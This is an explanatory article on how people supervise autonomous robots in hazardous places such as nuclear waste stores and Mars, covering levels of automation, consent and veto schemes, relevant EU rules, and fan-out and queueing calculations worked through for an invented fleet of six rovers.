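# Human supervision of autonomous robots in hazardous environments, and the limits of what a supervisor can track

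## What it means to supervise a robot in a dangerous place

A person supervises a robot by setting its goals, watching it pursue them and stepping in when something goes wrong. Supervision matters most in hazardous environments, where a robot does the work because a person would risk injury or death. Examples include radioactive waste stores, deep water, mines, collapsed buildings and other planets. The supervisor stays at a distance and is responsible for what the robot does out of sight. Engineers often call the supervisor an "operator".

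*Human–Robot Interaction* (Sheridan, 2016) traces today's robots back to mechanical arms that copied a person's hand movements to handle nuclear waste. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has written about such machines since the 1960s. His earlier chapter on space robots, *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics*, describes how Goertz, at Argonne National Laboratory, developed linkages around 1945 that let a person outside a shielded "hot cell" move radioactive material inside it. Electric motors and closed-circuit television then let the person sit any distance away, and navies and oil companies began to use remote arms in place of divers.

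Danger keeps people out of these places, but the robots still need human supervisors. Sheridan's reason is that much of the work is unpredictable or happens only once, so a machine built for one fixed routine can't do it. After the attack on the World Trade Center in 2001, robots went into voids under the rubble that neither people nor dogs could enter. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, plant workers with only brief training drove robots for hours while wearing protective suits, sometimes with radiation alarms sounding around them. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021) recount both cases in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, and the second shows that the person at the controls isn't always comfortable or safe.

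### What the distance takes away

A remote supervisor sees what a camera shows. *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework* (Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues, 2016) lists restricted views and poor depth perception among the reasons people find it hard to move a robot precisely near other objects. According to Sheridan's chapter, people who work a remote arm through video also easily lose track of where the arm is, which way it points and how fast it is moving. *Underwater Telerobotics and Virtual Reality* (Murray and Murphy) says that an undersea operator needs cues for orientation, a clear view of the workspace and close feedback from the arm, and that these are often hard to provide in real undersea operations.

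The link to the robot is unreliable. Thick concrete and rubble reduce how much data gets through. A cable would solve that, but it can snag. An undersea vehicle without a cable may send back only sonar or slow-scan video, which refreshes at long intervals. Verplank, in *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, proposed laying a prediction over that picture, and in simulation this gave good control under conditions that otherwise made control practically impossible. Delay causes trouble even when every message arrives. If the forces on a remote arm reach the operator's hand late, the hand reacts to something that is already over and the arm becomes unstable. Operators can avoid this by making a small move, waiting for the result and moving again, but this is slow.

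The hazard adds two difficulties. First, if a robot breaks down, nobody can safely walk in and restart it, and a team sent to retrieve it faces the danger that the robot was there to spare them. Second, some errors cannot be undone, such as puncturing a drum of waste. An object that slips from a gripper in space may drift out of reach, and when Sheridan wrote the space chapter, fear of such losses was discouraging the use of general-purpose grippers.

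### Six rovers in a waste store

In an invented example, a single supervisor works in a control room outside a store of radioactive waste drums. Six wheeled rovers patrol inside the store. Each rover drives a round of waypoints (marked positions on a map of the store), takes a radiation reading at each one, and keeps a set distance from the drums. It sends its position, its readings and a camera picture back by radio.

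A rover loses radio contact in some parts of the store. The map in the control room then keeps showing it at its last reported position, so the supervisor cannot tell whether it has driven on, stopped or got stuck against a rack.

### Between driving a robot and leaving it alone

In teleoperation, the supervisor drives the robot from a distance with continuous manual commands, usually through a joystick. In full autonomy, the robot controls all of its own capabilities. Supervisory control lies between the two. The supervisor gives the machine goals or limits, the machine carries them out with its own control loops, and the supervisor monitors and intervenes. A control loop is a cycle of measuring, comparing and correcting. For example, a rover measures its distance to the nearest drum, compares that with the distance it has to keep, steers away slightly and measures again.

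Teleoperation, supervisory control and full autonomy differ in what happens when a rover loses its radio link. A teleoperated rover has no driver without the link and should stop. A rover under supervisory control can finish its assigned round within the limits already set, and the supervisor learns afterwards how it went. A fully autonomous rover acts as it would have with the link, but people know less about what it is doing.

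Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a US National Research Council workshop, also distinguish two senses of supervisory control. In the strict sense, the computer closes the loop through its own sensors and acts on new information, with only a general authorization from the supervisor. In the looser sense, the computer expands a short command into detailed actions but doesn't check the results. Because the supervisor sees everything through the computer, they may not know which kind of control is in use. For example, a rover told to advance ten metres might measure its progress against the walls or just count wheel turns. The map looks the same in both cases until a wheel slips on a wet patch of floor, after which it shows the wrong position for the rover that counts wheel turns.

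A robot can offer more than one of these modes. Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues had 24 people (23 gave usable data) steer a simulated robot through a maze of 11 by 13.5 metres in three ways: by joystick alone, by clicking destinations on a map and letting the robot find its way, or by switching between the two whenever they liked. The researchers called the second mode "autonomy", but it was supervisory control, because a person still chose every destination. At set places they added noise to the robot's sensors or gave the person a distracting second task. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin later reported that switching could beat either fixed mode in various circumstances where the strengths of person and robot complemented each other. The result is believable, but the design favoured switching, because the noise and the distraction never came at the same time, so the person was free to take over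 whenever the robot was struggling. A supervisor responsible for six rovers in a store may not be free when one of them needs help.

As of 2021, robots in disaster response and nuclear decommissioning were still mostly teleoperated. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin give three reasons. The surroundings are disordered and keep changing. The work requires human judgement on incomplete information, such as deciding whether a victim is alive. And industries where mistakes have severe consequences tend to distrust autonomous systems, so at Fukushima people drove robots manually even though the robots had autonomous functions. Better software addresses the first reason directly and perhaps some of the second, but the third depends on what the people responsible are willing to rely on.

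Much of the thinking about supervisory control goes back to an MIT report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). Sheridan and Verplank reviewed how people control remote vehicles, arms and sensors under water, and asked how that control changes with the degree of automation, which engineers now describe in levels. They also considered models of how a person supervises a partly autonomous machine. The idea of supervisory control is older than the report. In his chapter on space, Sheridan credits work with Ferrell in 1967 with showing that supervisory control offers a way around time delay, since the robot makes the fast corrections itself and only goals and reports have to travel between it and the supervisor. Supervisory control had an advantage even without delay, because a machine on the spot can react to a collision or a slipping grip sooner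 than a distant person can.

### What a supervisor does

Sheridan divides the supervisor's work into five functions: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Sheridan and Hennessy define each function, but call teaching "instructing".

Planning means deciding what the machine should do, including the smaller goals that lead to the main one. Before a shift, the rover supervisor decides which aisles need readings, which rover takes each aisle, and what should make a rover turn back.

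Teaching means putting the plan into the computer in a form it can execute. For the rovers this might be a list of waypoints and a minimum distance, but it can be much more intricate. In a system that T. L. Brooks worked on at MIT in the late 1970s, an operator taught a mechanical arm to take a nut off a bolt. The operator placed the gripper on the nut and recorded the position, set a gripping force, recorded a half turn, and added a small outward pull. The operator then told the arm how to respond to the pull. If it met more than a certain force, the nut was still on the thread and the arm should go back and turn again. Otherwise, the arm should carry the nut to a box. The operator had to foresee both cases, because the arm had no instructions for any others.

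Monitoring means watching the automatic work to see whether it is satisfactory and making small adjustments while it continues. For example, the supervisor notices that rover 3 takes its readings too quickly to give a steady figure and lengthens its stops. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, treats discovering that the machine has failed or finished as a separate step after monitoring. This distinction is useful because a person can watch a screen and still miss the moment when a rover stops making progress.

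Sheridan and Hennessy use "intervening" only for interrupting the automatic loop to stop one task and start another, deal with an emergency by hand or make repairs. A wider definition is more useful for the rovers, covering anything the supervisor does to change what a rover is doing, from setting a new waypoint to triggering an emergency stop. For example, if rover 5 gets wedged between two racks, the supervisor may take the joystick and back it out.

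Learning means using experience to plan better. After a month, the supervisor knows that rovers tend to lose contact behind the north wall and no longer sends two there at once.

A supervisor's functions run on different timescales. The supervisor switches between monitoring and adjusting at very short intervals. After intervening, the supervisor usually goes back to giving the robot new instructions, and that cycle takes longer. What the supervisor learns changes the plan only after a long time. A staffing plan that counts only the hours spent watching screens therefore leaves out a good part of the job.

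### What goes on in the supervisor's head

Three terms describe the mental side of this work. The first is situation awareness, which means perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. *Situational Awareness*, a reference page from the engineering association IEEE, presents these as the three levels of Endsley's model, the most widely adopted account. Each level depends on those below it. The rover supervisor perceives that rover 2 has sent no position for ninety seconds. She understands why when she connects this with rover 2 heading behind the north wall, where the radio is weak. She then anticipates that it will reappear at the far end in another minute, and knows something is wrong if it doesn't.

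Situation awareness can fail at each level for different reasons. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care* applies Endsley's categories to 200 reported incidents. It lists data that were missing, hard to detect or unobserved as causes of errors at the first level. At the second level it lists a wrong or incomplete mental model, and an incomplete model can also cause errors at the third. The cases come from hospitals, but the categories also apply to supervising robots. A missing position report from a rover is a failure at the first level. A supervisor who has the report can still draw the wrong conclusion from it, and a larger screen won't fix that.

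Workload is the share of a person's mental and physical capacity that a task takes up. It depends on the person and their other tasks, so the number of robots alone doesn't determine it. Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues deliberately raised participants' workload with a second task. When the robot entered a certain part of the maze, the participant had to look at ten cards, each showing two three-dimensional shapes, and say aloud whether the shapes were the same object rotated or mirror images. At a real site, the second task is more likely to be reporting to a team leader.

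A mental model is the supervisor's own picture of how the robot works and what it will do. Sheridan's 1984 report on such models also includes the process under control, the surroundings and the goals. It distinguishes how specific a belief is from how well it matches the truth. Suppose the store has sixteen sections and a rover has stopped transmitting. In the usual measure of information, a supervisor who is certain which section it is in has log₂ 16 = 4 bits of knowledge. One who gives one section a probability of one half and two others a quarter each has 2.5 bits. The first supervisor still has 4 bits if the rover is somewhere else, because the measure counts only how specific the belief is.

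Sheridan therefore adds a second measure, calibration, which compares the belief with the truth. The measured error is infinite when someone assigns zero probability to a state that turns out to be real, because no later evidence can restore a possibility they have completely ruled out. For example, a supervisor who is sure that the rovers always stop when they lose contact won't look for one that kept going.

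### Two questions for the person in charge

*Supervisory Control Systems* (Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 1983) describes the jobs in which people oversee automated systems, including deep-ocean robots. It says that decisions in these jobs can be very costly, and that doing the work well requires people to absorb large amounts of information quickly and make fairly complex inferences. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) wrote that a supervisor can't be aware of everything happening in such a system at once, and may be unable to weigh all the factors in a decision even with all the information at hand. They added that activity at other levels of the system tends to be hidden from view, which is efficient while things run normally but makes it very hard to judge the state of the system when they don't.

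A supervisor can reach one of these limits without reaching the other. A supervisor with one rover instead of six will have plenty of time to watch it, but may have no idea why it turns round halfway down an aisle. Another may know exactly how the rovers choose their routes and still lose track when three of them need help within the same minute. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can supervise at a stated level of performance. Assigning no more robots than that would help the second supervisor but do little for the first.

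Anyone who puts a person in charge of robots in a dangerous place therefore needs to know whether the supervisor can keep up with the robots and whether the supervisor can understand them.

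## Deciding what the robot may do without asking

Before the six rovers start their rounds, someone has to list the decisions that will come up in the store and assign each one to the rover, the supervisor, or both. Otherwise, the programmer who wrote the rovers' default behaviour will in effect have made those assignments. When a decision is shared, the rover proposes an action and either waits for the supervisor's approval (consent) or goes ahead unless the supervisor objects in time (veto).

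### Ten levels and four stages

Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on undersea robots puts the options on a ten-level scale. The table applies the scale, in its later standard wording, to a rover that finds its aisle blocked and needs another route.

| Level | What the rover's computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the supervisor finds a route |
| 2 | Shows all the possible routes |
| 3 | Shows a short list |
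| 4 | Recommends one route |
| 5 | Recommends one route and takes it if the supervisor approves |
| 6 | Announces a route and takes it unless the supervisor vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Takes a route, then always reports it |
| 8 | Takes a route and reports it only if the supervisor asks |
| 9 | Takes a route and reports it only if the computer's own rules call for a report |
| 10 | Takes a route and ignores the supervisor |

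Consent is level 5 and veto is level 6. At level 7 the supervisor can no longer prevent the detour but still hears about it. From level 8 upwards she may not hear about it, so she can be wrong about where the rovers are even when the radio works.

A single level of automation is too coarse to describe a whole robot, because a robot does several kinds of work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore split the work into four stages, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A rover might measure radiation and plot the readings on a map without help, leave the choice of route to the supervisor, and then drive the chosen route by itself. Its level of automation would be high at every stage except choosing an action, which carries most of the responsibility.

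Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to judge each combination mainly by its effects on the person's workload, situation awareness, complacency (checking too little because the automation usually works) and skill. Designers would then consider reliability, the consequences of a wrong action and how easily the parts fit together. The effects on the person came first because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. An automatic radiation map saves the supervisor from plotting readings, but she now has to notice when a sensor has drifted, which is harder if she never sees the readings.

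### What a level leaves out

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues objected in *Coactive Design* (2014) that levels hide how people and machines depend on each other. A level records who performs a function, as though the other party could then forget about it, but in joint work each party usually needs something from the other even while doing its own part.

Two rovers may both be at level 7 because they choose their own routes and report afterwards. One might work in a store where nothing ever moves, while the other works where staff shift drums every afternoon, and it needs the supervisor to tell it which aisles will be blocked. If the supervisor forgets to pass on the schedule, only the second rover fails, though both are at the same level. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues proposed going through the work task by task, asking who can do each task, who could help, and what each party must be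 able to observe, predict and direct in the other for the help to succeed.

Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a commentary by the human-factors researcher David Kaber, agreed with him that the existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They called the gap between the models' predictions and real observations frustrating. A designer who picks level 5 from the scale therefore can't assume that the supervisor's workload will match the model's prediction.

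Levels are still useful for writing down permissions. The person responsible for a store has to know whether a rover needs approval before it enters an aisle, and the scale is a short, unambiguous way to specify this. It can't be used to determine whether approval should be required, or what the supervisor must know to give it sensibly.

### Four tests for each decision

Whether a robot may act without asking usually depends on how soon harm could follow, how long messages take to travel between the robot and its supervisor, whether anyone can undo the action, and which of the two has better information.

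Time and delay belong in one calculation. Let H be the time from the moment the rover detects a problem until harm occurs if it carries on. Let D be the delay in each direction, P the time the supervisor needs to notice the message, understand it and decide, and S the time the rover needs to carry out the answer. The supervisor can make the decision only if

2D + P + S < H

Suppose a rover travelling at 0.5 metres per second detects a fallen bracket 1.5 metres ahead. It will reach the bracket in 3 seconds, so H is 3 seconds. With a delay of 0.1 seconds each way and half a second for braking, the supervisor has 2.3 seconds to notice, understand and decide, which is not enough if she is looking at another rover.

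If the rover can stop and wait safely, however, H becomes very long and the supervisor has time for almost anything else. This is a good reason to make stopping the first thing the robot may do without asking.

Reversibility matters because a supervisor can correct a bad detour afterwards but can't undo a punctured drum. The information needed for a decision is often split between the robot and the supervisor. The rover has the current distance to the rack and the current radiation reading, while the supervisor knows about deliveries, the other rovers and how badly the site needs the measurement. Whichever of them has the final say needs the other's information before deciding.

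Applied to four decisions in the store, the tests give these assignments:

| Decision | What settles it | Assignment | With no radio link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop before an obstacle | Harm within seconds; the rover's sensors know best | Rover alone | Stops anyway |
| Reroute | Little harm; easy to undo | Rover alone within approved aisles, then a report | Reroutes and reports later |
| Enter a high-radiation area | The rover can wait outside; retrieval would be hard; the supervisor knows whether the reading is worth it | Supervisor's consent | Waits outside |
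| Touch a drum | Damage may be permanent; the rover can wait | Supervisor's consent for each contact, with a clear camera view | Doesn't touch |

The rows interact, because a rover that is free to choose its route could enter the high-radiation area without consent if the shortest detour runs through it. The limit therefore has to apply to the area itself, whatever command takes the rover there. Stopping can also cause problems. A rover that stops in an aisle may block another, and one that stops inside a high-radiation area keeps accumulating the dose that damages its electronics, so consent to enter that area should also cover the route out.

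The limits also have to be enforced. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe how their company's control software separates the component that proposes actions from the one that can refuse them. Machine-learned models may suggest and rank actions, a rules engine checks each consequential action against fixed limits before it runs, and a person keeps the power to override. The company's strongest results come from engineering simulation and space operations, so they prove little about rovers. The separation is still sensible, because if the same learned planner both picks the route and checks whether it is allowed, one mistake can make both steps fail.

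### When silence counts as approval

A veto is attractive to a busy supervisor because she can let good proposals through without doing anything. Suppose rover 4 reports that it will enter the high-radiation area in 60 seconds unless she refuses. It receives no reply if she agrees, but also if she hasn't seen the message, if the message never arrived, or if her refusal got lost. The rover can't distinguish these cases, so it enters the area in all of them.

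Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten messages get through in each direction, and that of the proposals that reach her, the supervisor answers eight in ten before time runs out. If the rover goes ahead unless she refuses, the chance that she can stop an unwanted entry is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65 per cent, and the rover makes the other 35 per cent of unwanted entries. If the rover must wait for her consent, it makes no unwanted entries, but the same lost and late messages hold up about 35 per cent of the good proposals.

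If the link fails completely, the supervisor can't veto anything, and the rover carries out every planned action when the timer runs out. It then behaves as if it were at level 7, except that its report doesn't get through either. The link is also likely to fail at bad moments, since the concrete that blocks the radio may surround the most radioactive drums.

Engineers can reduce the danger by making the rover stop the countdown and wait whenever it loses a regular signal from the control room. This protects against a dead link but not against a supervisor who is looking elsewhere. Only the supervisor can confirm that she read the message, since the system can detect only that it was displayed. If the rover waits for her confirmation, the arrangement is close to requiring her consent.

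A timeout makes more sense when waiting is dangerous. *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes rescue drones that raise an alert when the battery runs low and eventually fly home on their own. They can't wait for consent because a drone comes down when its battery is empty. The right default still depends on the mission. In a man-overboard search, a drone that has found the victim, with no other drone or rescue unit nearby, would stay and land in the water as a beacon, though a person could override this and send it home.

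### Changing permissions during a mission

The level of independence that suits a robot at the start of a shift may be wrong an hour later. Adjustable autonomy lets people, or the robot itself, change that level during the mission. Agrawal and colleagues treat this as granting and revoking permissions. For example, a drone must ask a person to confirm a sighting before it tracks a possible victim, unless it has permission to start tracking at once. If the weather changes to conditions that the drone's image-recognition software wasn't trained on, the supervisor can revoke that permission and leave the others in place.

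Researchers disagree more about who should start such changes than about whether to allow them. In Chiou and colleagues' maze experiment, only the person could switch modes. One participant switched 37 times, taking over briefly where he thought the robot was doing badly, such as at sharp corners. In *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation*, Chiou (2017) also built a controller that could switch modes by itself. A planning program calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal. The controller compares this with the actual speed, smooths the difference and uses the result to decide whether to switch.

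In simulation, participants did better on the driving task when both they and the controller could switch control of the robot than when only one of them could. They rated the work hardest when they had to do all the switching themselves. This supports letting the controller make some of the switches, at least in a maze, where speed is a fair measure of success. Speed is often a poor measure in the waste store. If a supervisor slowed down to look at a stain on a drum, this type of controller could easily mistake that for struggling and might take control of the rover when she most needed it.

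*Supporting Complex Robot Behaviors with Simple Interaction Tools*, by Bruemmer, Gertman and colleagues, reports that in experiments at Idaho National Laboratory, operators who couldn't predict the robot ended up in a "fight for control", trying to block or counter its moves. Participants who understood and trusted the robot's behaviour did much better than they had with plain teleoperation, while those who found its initiative confusing did worse. The effect of added autonomy therefore depended on what the person expected, which an average over all participants would hide.

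Switching can also fail in more ordinary ways. The supervisor takes the joystick to back rover 5 out from between two racks, then turns to rover 2 and forgets to hand control back. Rover 5 stands still while she believes it is patrolling. It is worse if she wrongly thinks a rover is under manual control and will stay put, because she may send another one past it just as it resumes its round. Taking over by hand also has a mechanical problem. In the MIT system with which an operator taught an arm to remove a nut, the operator's control arm and the robot's arm could be in different positions at takeover, and the system had to clear the mismatch before work could continue. A supervisor who has been watching five other rovers also needs time to take over.

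The safest rule for the store seems to be that a rover may reduce its own independence at any time, by stopping or requesting help, but only a named person may increase it. The exception is lost contact, when the rover may have to act without the supervisor. She should grant permission for this beforehand, for particular aisles and a limited time. The display should show each rover's current mode next to its position.

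### Practice at nuclear sites, on Mars and in mines

At nuclear sites, a person may still guide the robot's every movement when it has to touch something. Sellafield, a nuclear site in north-west England, takes hundreds of swabs a day to check surfaces for contamination. According to the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *New robot swabbing technology trialled for the first time at Sellafield*, engineers recently sent a four-legged robot into a restricted area to take swabs. The operator used a hand controller with touch feedback, and software converted the hand's movements into commands for the robot's arm in real time. The area contained radioactive material, but the simulated spill was blue chalk. The trial showed that a person can swab from a distance, but it gave no evidence that a robot can decide where or how hard to wipe, and under the tests above there was little reason to let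 it.

Moving around is easier to hand over to the robot. In 2026 the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) reported a trial in an empty shop unit that stood in for a building contaminated with chemical, biological or radioactive material. The machines included an autonomous fleet that people can switch to remote control when necessary. This is adjustable autonomy in a realistic setting, but Dstl gives no figures for how often people had to take control.

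A Mars rover has to make some driving decisions without asking because a reply from Earth takes too long. Supervisors normally send it a batch of instructions for a day's work and see the results afterwards. According to NASA JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), human planners have for 28 years drawn routes as chains of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. A signal takes about twenty minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, so a rover would wait about forty minutes for an answer. On 10 December 2025 Perseverance drove 246 metres in two and a half hours. At that average speed, it would cover about 65 metres before a reply could reach it. The rover therefore steers around obstacles between waypoints by itself, using a system called AutoNav.

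An AI system planned the route for that drive and for one of 210 metres two days earlier, the first time this had been done on another planet. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the rover for NASA, used Claude, a model made by Anthropic. The model placed the waypoints using orbital images and data on the slope of the ground. Engineers then ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, before they sent anything to Mars.

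NASA JPL says the route was created without input from human route planners. Anthropic says the engineers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. Pictures from the ground, which the model hadn't received, showed the sand ripples on either side of one narrow corridor more clearly, so the drivers divided the route there more finely. Both accounts can be true if "without input" refers only to the first draft. On the ten-level scale, this is consent, because the AI proposed a complete route and people could change or reject it before the rover moved.

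The caution is there because a driving mistake can be irreversible. The rover Spirit drove into a sand trap in 2009 and never got out. The engineers estimate that the method will halve planning time, but this figure was reported by the company whose model they used, and there have been only two drives. Either way, the case for requiring human approval is strong here, because the plan can wait on Earth while people check it.

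Mining companies gave trucks more freedom much earlier, by making the surroundings predictable. Rio Tinto began trials of driverless haul trucks in the Pilbara region of Western Australia in 2008 and later supervised such trucks from Perth, roughly 1,500 kilometres away. In the systems that mines adopted over the following decade, central software assigned each truck its route and right of way, and a truck stopped by itself if it detected an obstacle. Staff dealt with exceptions and didn't approve each manoeuvre. This was possible because the mining companies mapped the haul roads, controlled who entered and tracked the crewed vehicles among the trucks. A collapsed building has none of these safeguards, so experience with haul trucks is of little use in deciding how much freedom a rescue robot should have.

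### What the law fixes

The European Union's main rules for machine design are in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Machinery Regulation. Before an amendment in July 2026, its general starting date was 20 January 2027. Its "supervisory function" for autonomous mobile machines is narrower than supervisory control. A guide for manufacturers from HMS Networks, a supplier of industrial communication equipment, explains that the supervisor must be able to receive information about the machine remotely. *Forced to act*, an article in the trade magazine *Computer & Automation*, adds that the supervisor must also be able to stop and restart the machine safely or move it to a safe position.

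The Regulation also requires the machine's control system to perform its safety functions by itself even when a remote supervisor orders an action, so a rover's obstacle stop must keep working whatever the supervisor commands. The machine must not be able to operate while the supervisory function is inactive, which is hard to reconcile with a rover that keeps patrolling behind a wall where no signal reaches it. Anyone planning such patrols should settle this with the manufacturer before buying the rover. The manufacturer must also state the machine's intended travel, working areas and danger zones in the instructions, which the site can use as a starting point for its own map of permissions.

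The Regulation excludes machinery designed for or used in a nuclear installation if conforming to it "may undermine the nuclear safety of that installation". Working among waste drums is therefore not enough to exempt a rover. The EU's rules don't apply to Sellafield, which is in the United Kingdom.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, resist relying on it too much, override its output and stop it safely. As of October 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Leaseurope's *New application dates high-risk AI system rules* gives postponed dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

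The AI Act also may not apply directly to a given robot. The law that postponed the dates took effect on 27 July 2026. It amended the Machinery Regulation as well as the AI Act, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). To find out which of the two governs its rovers, a site has to read the amended texts together, and a copy of the Machinery Regulation from before July is out of date.

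None of these European provisions limits the number of robots per person, but Part 107 of the US aviation rules does for drones weighing less than 55 pounds (about 25 kilograms). One person may pilot only one such drone at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration grants a waiver. The limit is the same whether a drone needs constant steering or flies a whole search pattern by itself, although in a US military field exercise one person supervised a swarm of more than 100 robots.

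## Calculating how many robots one person can supervise

A supervisor can look after several robots only because each one works for a while without her. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) bases its calculation on two measured times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the supervisor must spend on it to bring it back to its best performance.

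Suppose each rover in the waste store patrols for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of the supervisor's time, perhaps to confirm a doubtful reading and assign the next aisle. Once she has dealt with rover 1, she has 9 minutes before it needs her again. Nine one-minute interactions fit into that gap, so she can supervise nine other rovers as well as rover 1:

FO = NT/IT + 1 = 9/1 + 1 = 10

FO stands for fan-out, a measure that Olsen and Goodrich described in 2003.

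Each rover takes IT/(NT + IT) of the operator's time, which is 1/10 here, so ten rovers take all of it. She has no time for other work, such as writing a report, and the plan works only if each rover needs her just as she finishes with the previous one. Crandall and colleagues therefore treat fan-out as an upper bound, and only for identical robots that work independently.

They test a mixed team by checking that each robot's neglect time is long enough for the supervisor to deal with all the others. Say the store has five ordinary rovers and one with an arm, which runs for 3 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of attention. The five ordinary rovers need 5 minutes in total, so the team fails the test. The test is slightly too strict because it assumes that the supervisor visits every robot once per round. She could keep this team going by visiting the rover with the arm after three of the others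 and again after the remaining two, leaving her only one free minute in every ten.

### Measuring the two times

Researchers measure neglect time by diverting a person's attention from a robot and recording how well it keeps working. Crandall and colleagues had 40 students guide a simulated robot through mazes by using a joystick, telling it what to do at the next junction, or giving it a list of waypoints. The students then had to leave the robot for a set period while they controlled a second robot or did arithmetic. After 30 seconds without attention, a robot with waypoints was still working at about 40 per cent of its capacity, while a robot controlled by either of the other methods had almost or completely stopped making progress.

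Neglect time therefore depends on the control method as well as the robot. It also depends on the surroundings, since clutter and side passages shorten it, and on the minimum acceptable performance. When that minimum is higher, the operator has to attend to each robot sooner, so fan-out is lower. A claim that one person can supervise ten robots means little without the level of performance required.

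The researchers then tried two of the methods with a real robot in a condemned building. The robot's estimate of its own position was imprecise, so a waypoint placed on the map didn't always match the intended spot on the floor. Waypoints still gave the longer neglect time, but junction-by-junction commands now gave better performance while the person was attending to the robot. A site should measure both times on its own floor with its own staff, because the figures also depend on the operators' skill.

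The method can predict how well a small team of robots will do. Crandall and colleagues measured the two times with 13 people and used them to predict how fast 24 others would complete a search with three robots. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex mazes with the less independent robots, people finished much sooner than predicted. They had spread the robots out and ignored any with no target nearby. The overload did show up in the model's predictions, which gave no benefit from a third robot in those cases.

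Ignoring a robot did no harm in that experiment because any robot could collect any target. In the waste store, however, an ignored rover may be stuck in an aisle that nobody is measuring. *Workload, awareness and automation in multiple-robot supervision* (Wong and Seet, 2017) lists dropping part of the work as one way people cope with overload, and warns that they sometimes drop the important part.

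### Adding the time a robot spends waiting

A rover that needs help doesn't always get it at once. Mary Cummings and her colleagues, who study the control of several drones by one person, added this waiting time (WT) to the formula:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Waiting time has three parts. The rover waits while the supervisor is busy with other robots, and it waits if she hasn't noticed that it needs her. It also waits while she recalls where it was going, what she last told it and why it has stopped. Wong and Seet see this repeated effort to catch up as part of what makes supervising several robots different from supervising one.

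If a rover waits 25 seconds in the queue, another 15 seconds because she hasn't noticed it, and another 20 seconds while she recalls its situation, WT is one minute. The formula then gives 9/2 + 1 = 5.5, so she can supervise five rovers instead of ten.

Recall time is easy to leave out or count twice. The interaction time already includes it if the engineer starts timing when the supervisor turns to the rover, but not if timing starts at her first command.

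Queueing time causes a different problem because it depends on the number of rovers, which the formula is supposed to calculate. An engineer can get round this by choosing a number of rovers first and working out the resulting wait.

### Treating the supervisor as a queue

Queueing theory has a standard model for one repairer who looks after a fixed group of machines, which here are the supervisor and the rovers. The model assumes that patrols last 9 minutes on average and interactions 1 minute, and that both follow an exponential distribution. Short times are common and long ones occasional, and a rover that has patrolled for eight minutes is no more likely to need help in the next minute than one that has just set off.

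Let N be the number of rovers and r the ratio IT/NT, here 1/9. The model gives a weight to each possible number k of rovers that are out of action, either waiting or with the supervisor:

w₀ = 1, and wₖ = wₖ₋₁ × (N − k + 1) × r

The bracket is the number of rovers still patrolling, any of which could be the next to need help. With six rovers, the weights for zero to six out of action are 1, 0.667, 0.370, 0.165, 0.055, 0.012 and 0.001, which add up to 2.270. The supervisor is free when no rover is out of action, which is 1/2.270 or 44 per cent of the time, and busy for the other 56 per cent.

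The supervisor handles one rover per minute while busy, or 0.559 per minute when idle time is included. On average, she attends to each of the six rovers every 6/0.559 = 10.72 minutes. Patrolling takes 9 of those minutes and the interaction takes 1, which leaves 0.72 minutes, or 43 seconds, of waiting.

For ten rovers, the weights add up to 5.954, so the supervisor is busy 83 per cent of the time. She attends to each rover every 10/0.832 = 12.02 minutes, and the rover spends about 2 of those minutes waiting for her.

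A second calculation checks the wait. A rover that needs help waits an average of one minute for each rover already out of action. With nine other rovers, the model gives an average of 2.02 out of action, and with five others it gives 0.72. The average waits are therefore 2.02 and 0.72 minutes, which match the first calculation.

| Rovers | Supervisor busy | Average wait | Requests that wait over 5 minutes | Rovers patrolling, on average |
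|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 56% | 43 seconds | 1.6% | 5.0 |
| 8 | 71% | 1 minute 15 seconds | 4.4% | 6.4 |
| 10 | 83% | 2 minutes | 10.6% | 7.5 |

Going from six rovers to ten adds only about two and a half working rovers, with the rest of the gain lost to time spent waiting in the queue. Ten rovers make about 50 requests an hour, and about five of those wait more than 5 minutes. With six rovers, a wait that long happens about once every two hours.

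The rovers wait only because patrol and interaction times vary. If every patrol lasted exactly 9 minutes and every interaction exactly 1, ten rovers could take turns and none would wait. Real times probably vary less than in the exponential model, though a few very long interactions, such as freeing a wedged rover, could make the waits longer than those in the table.

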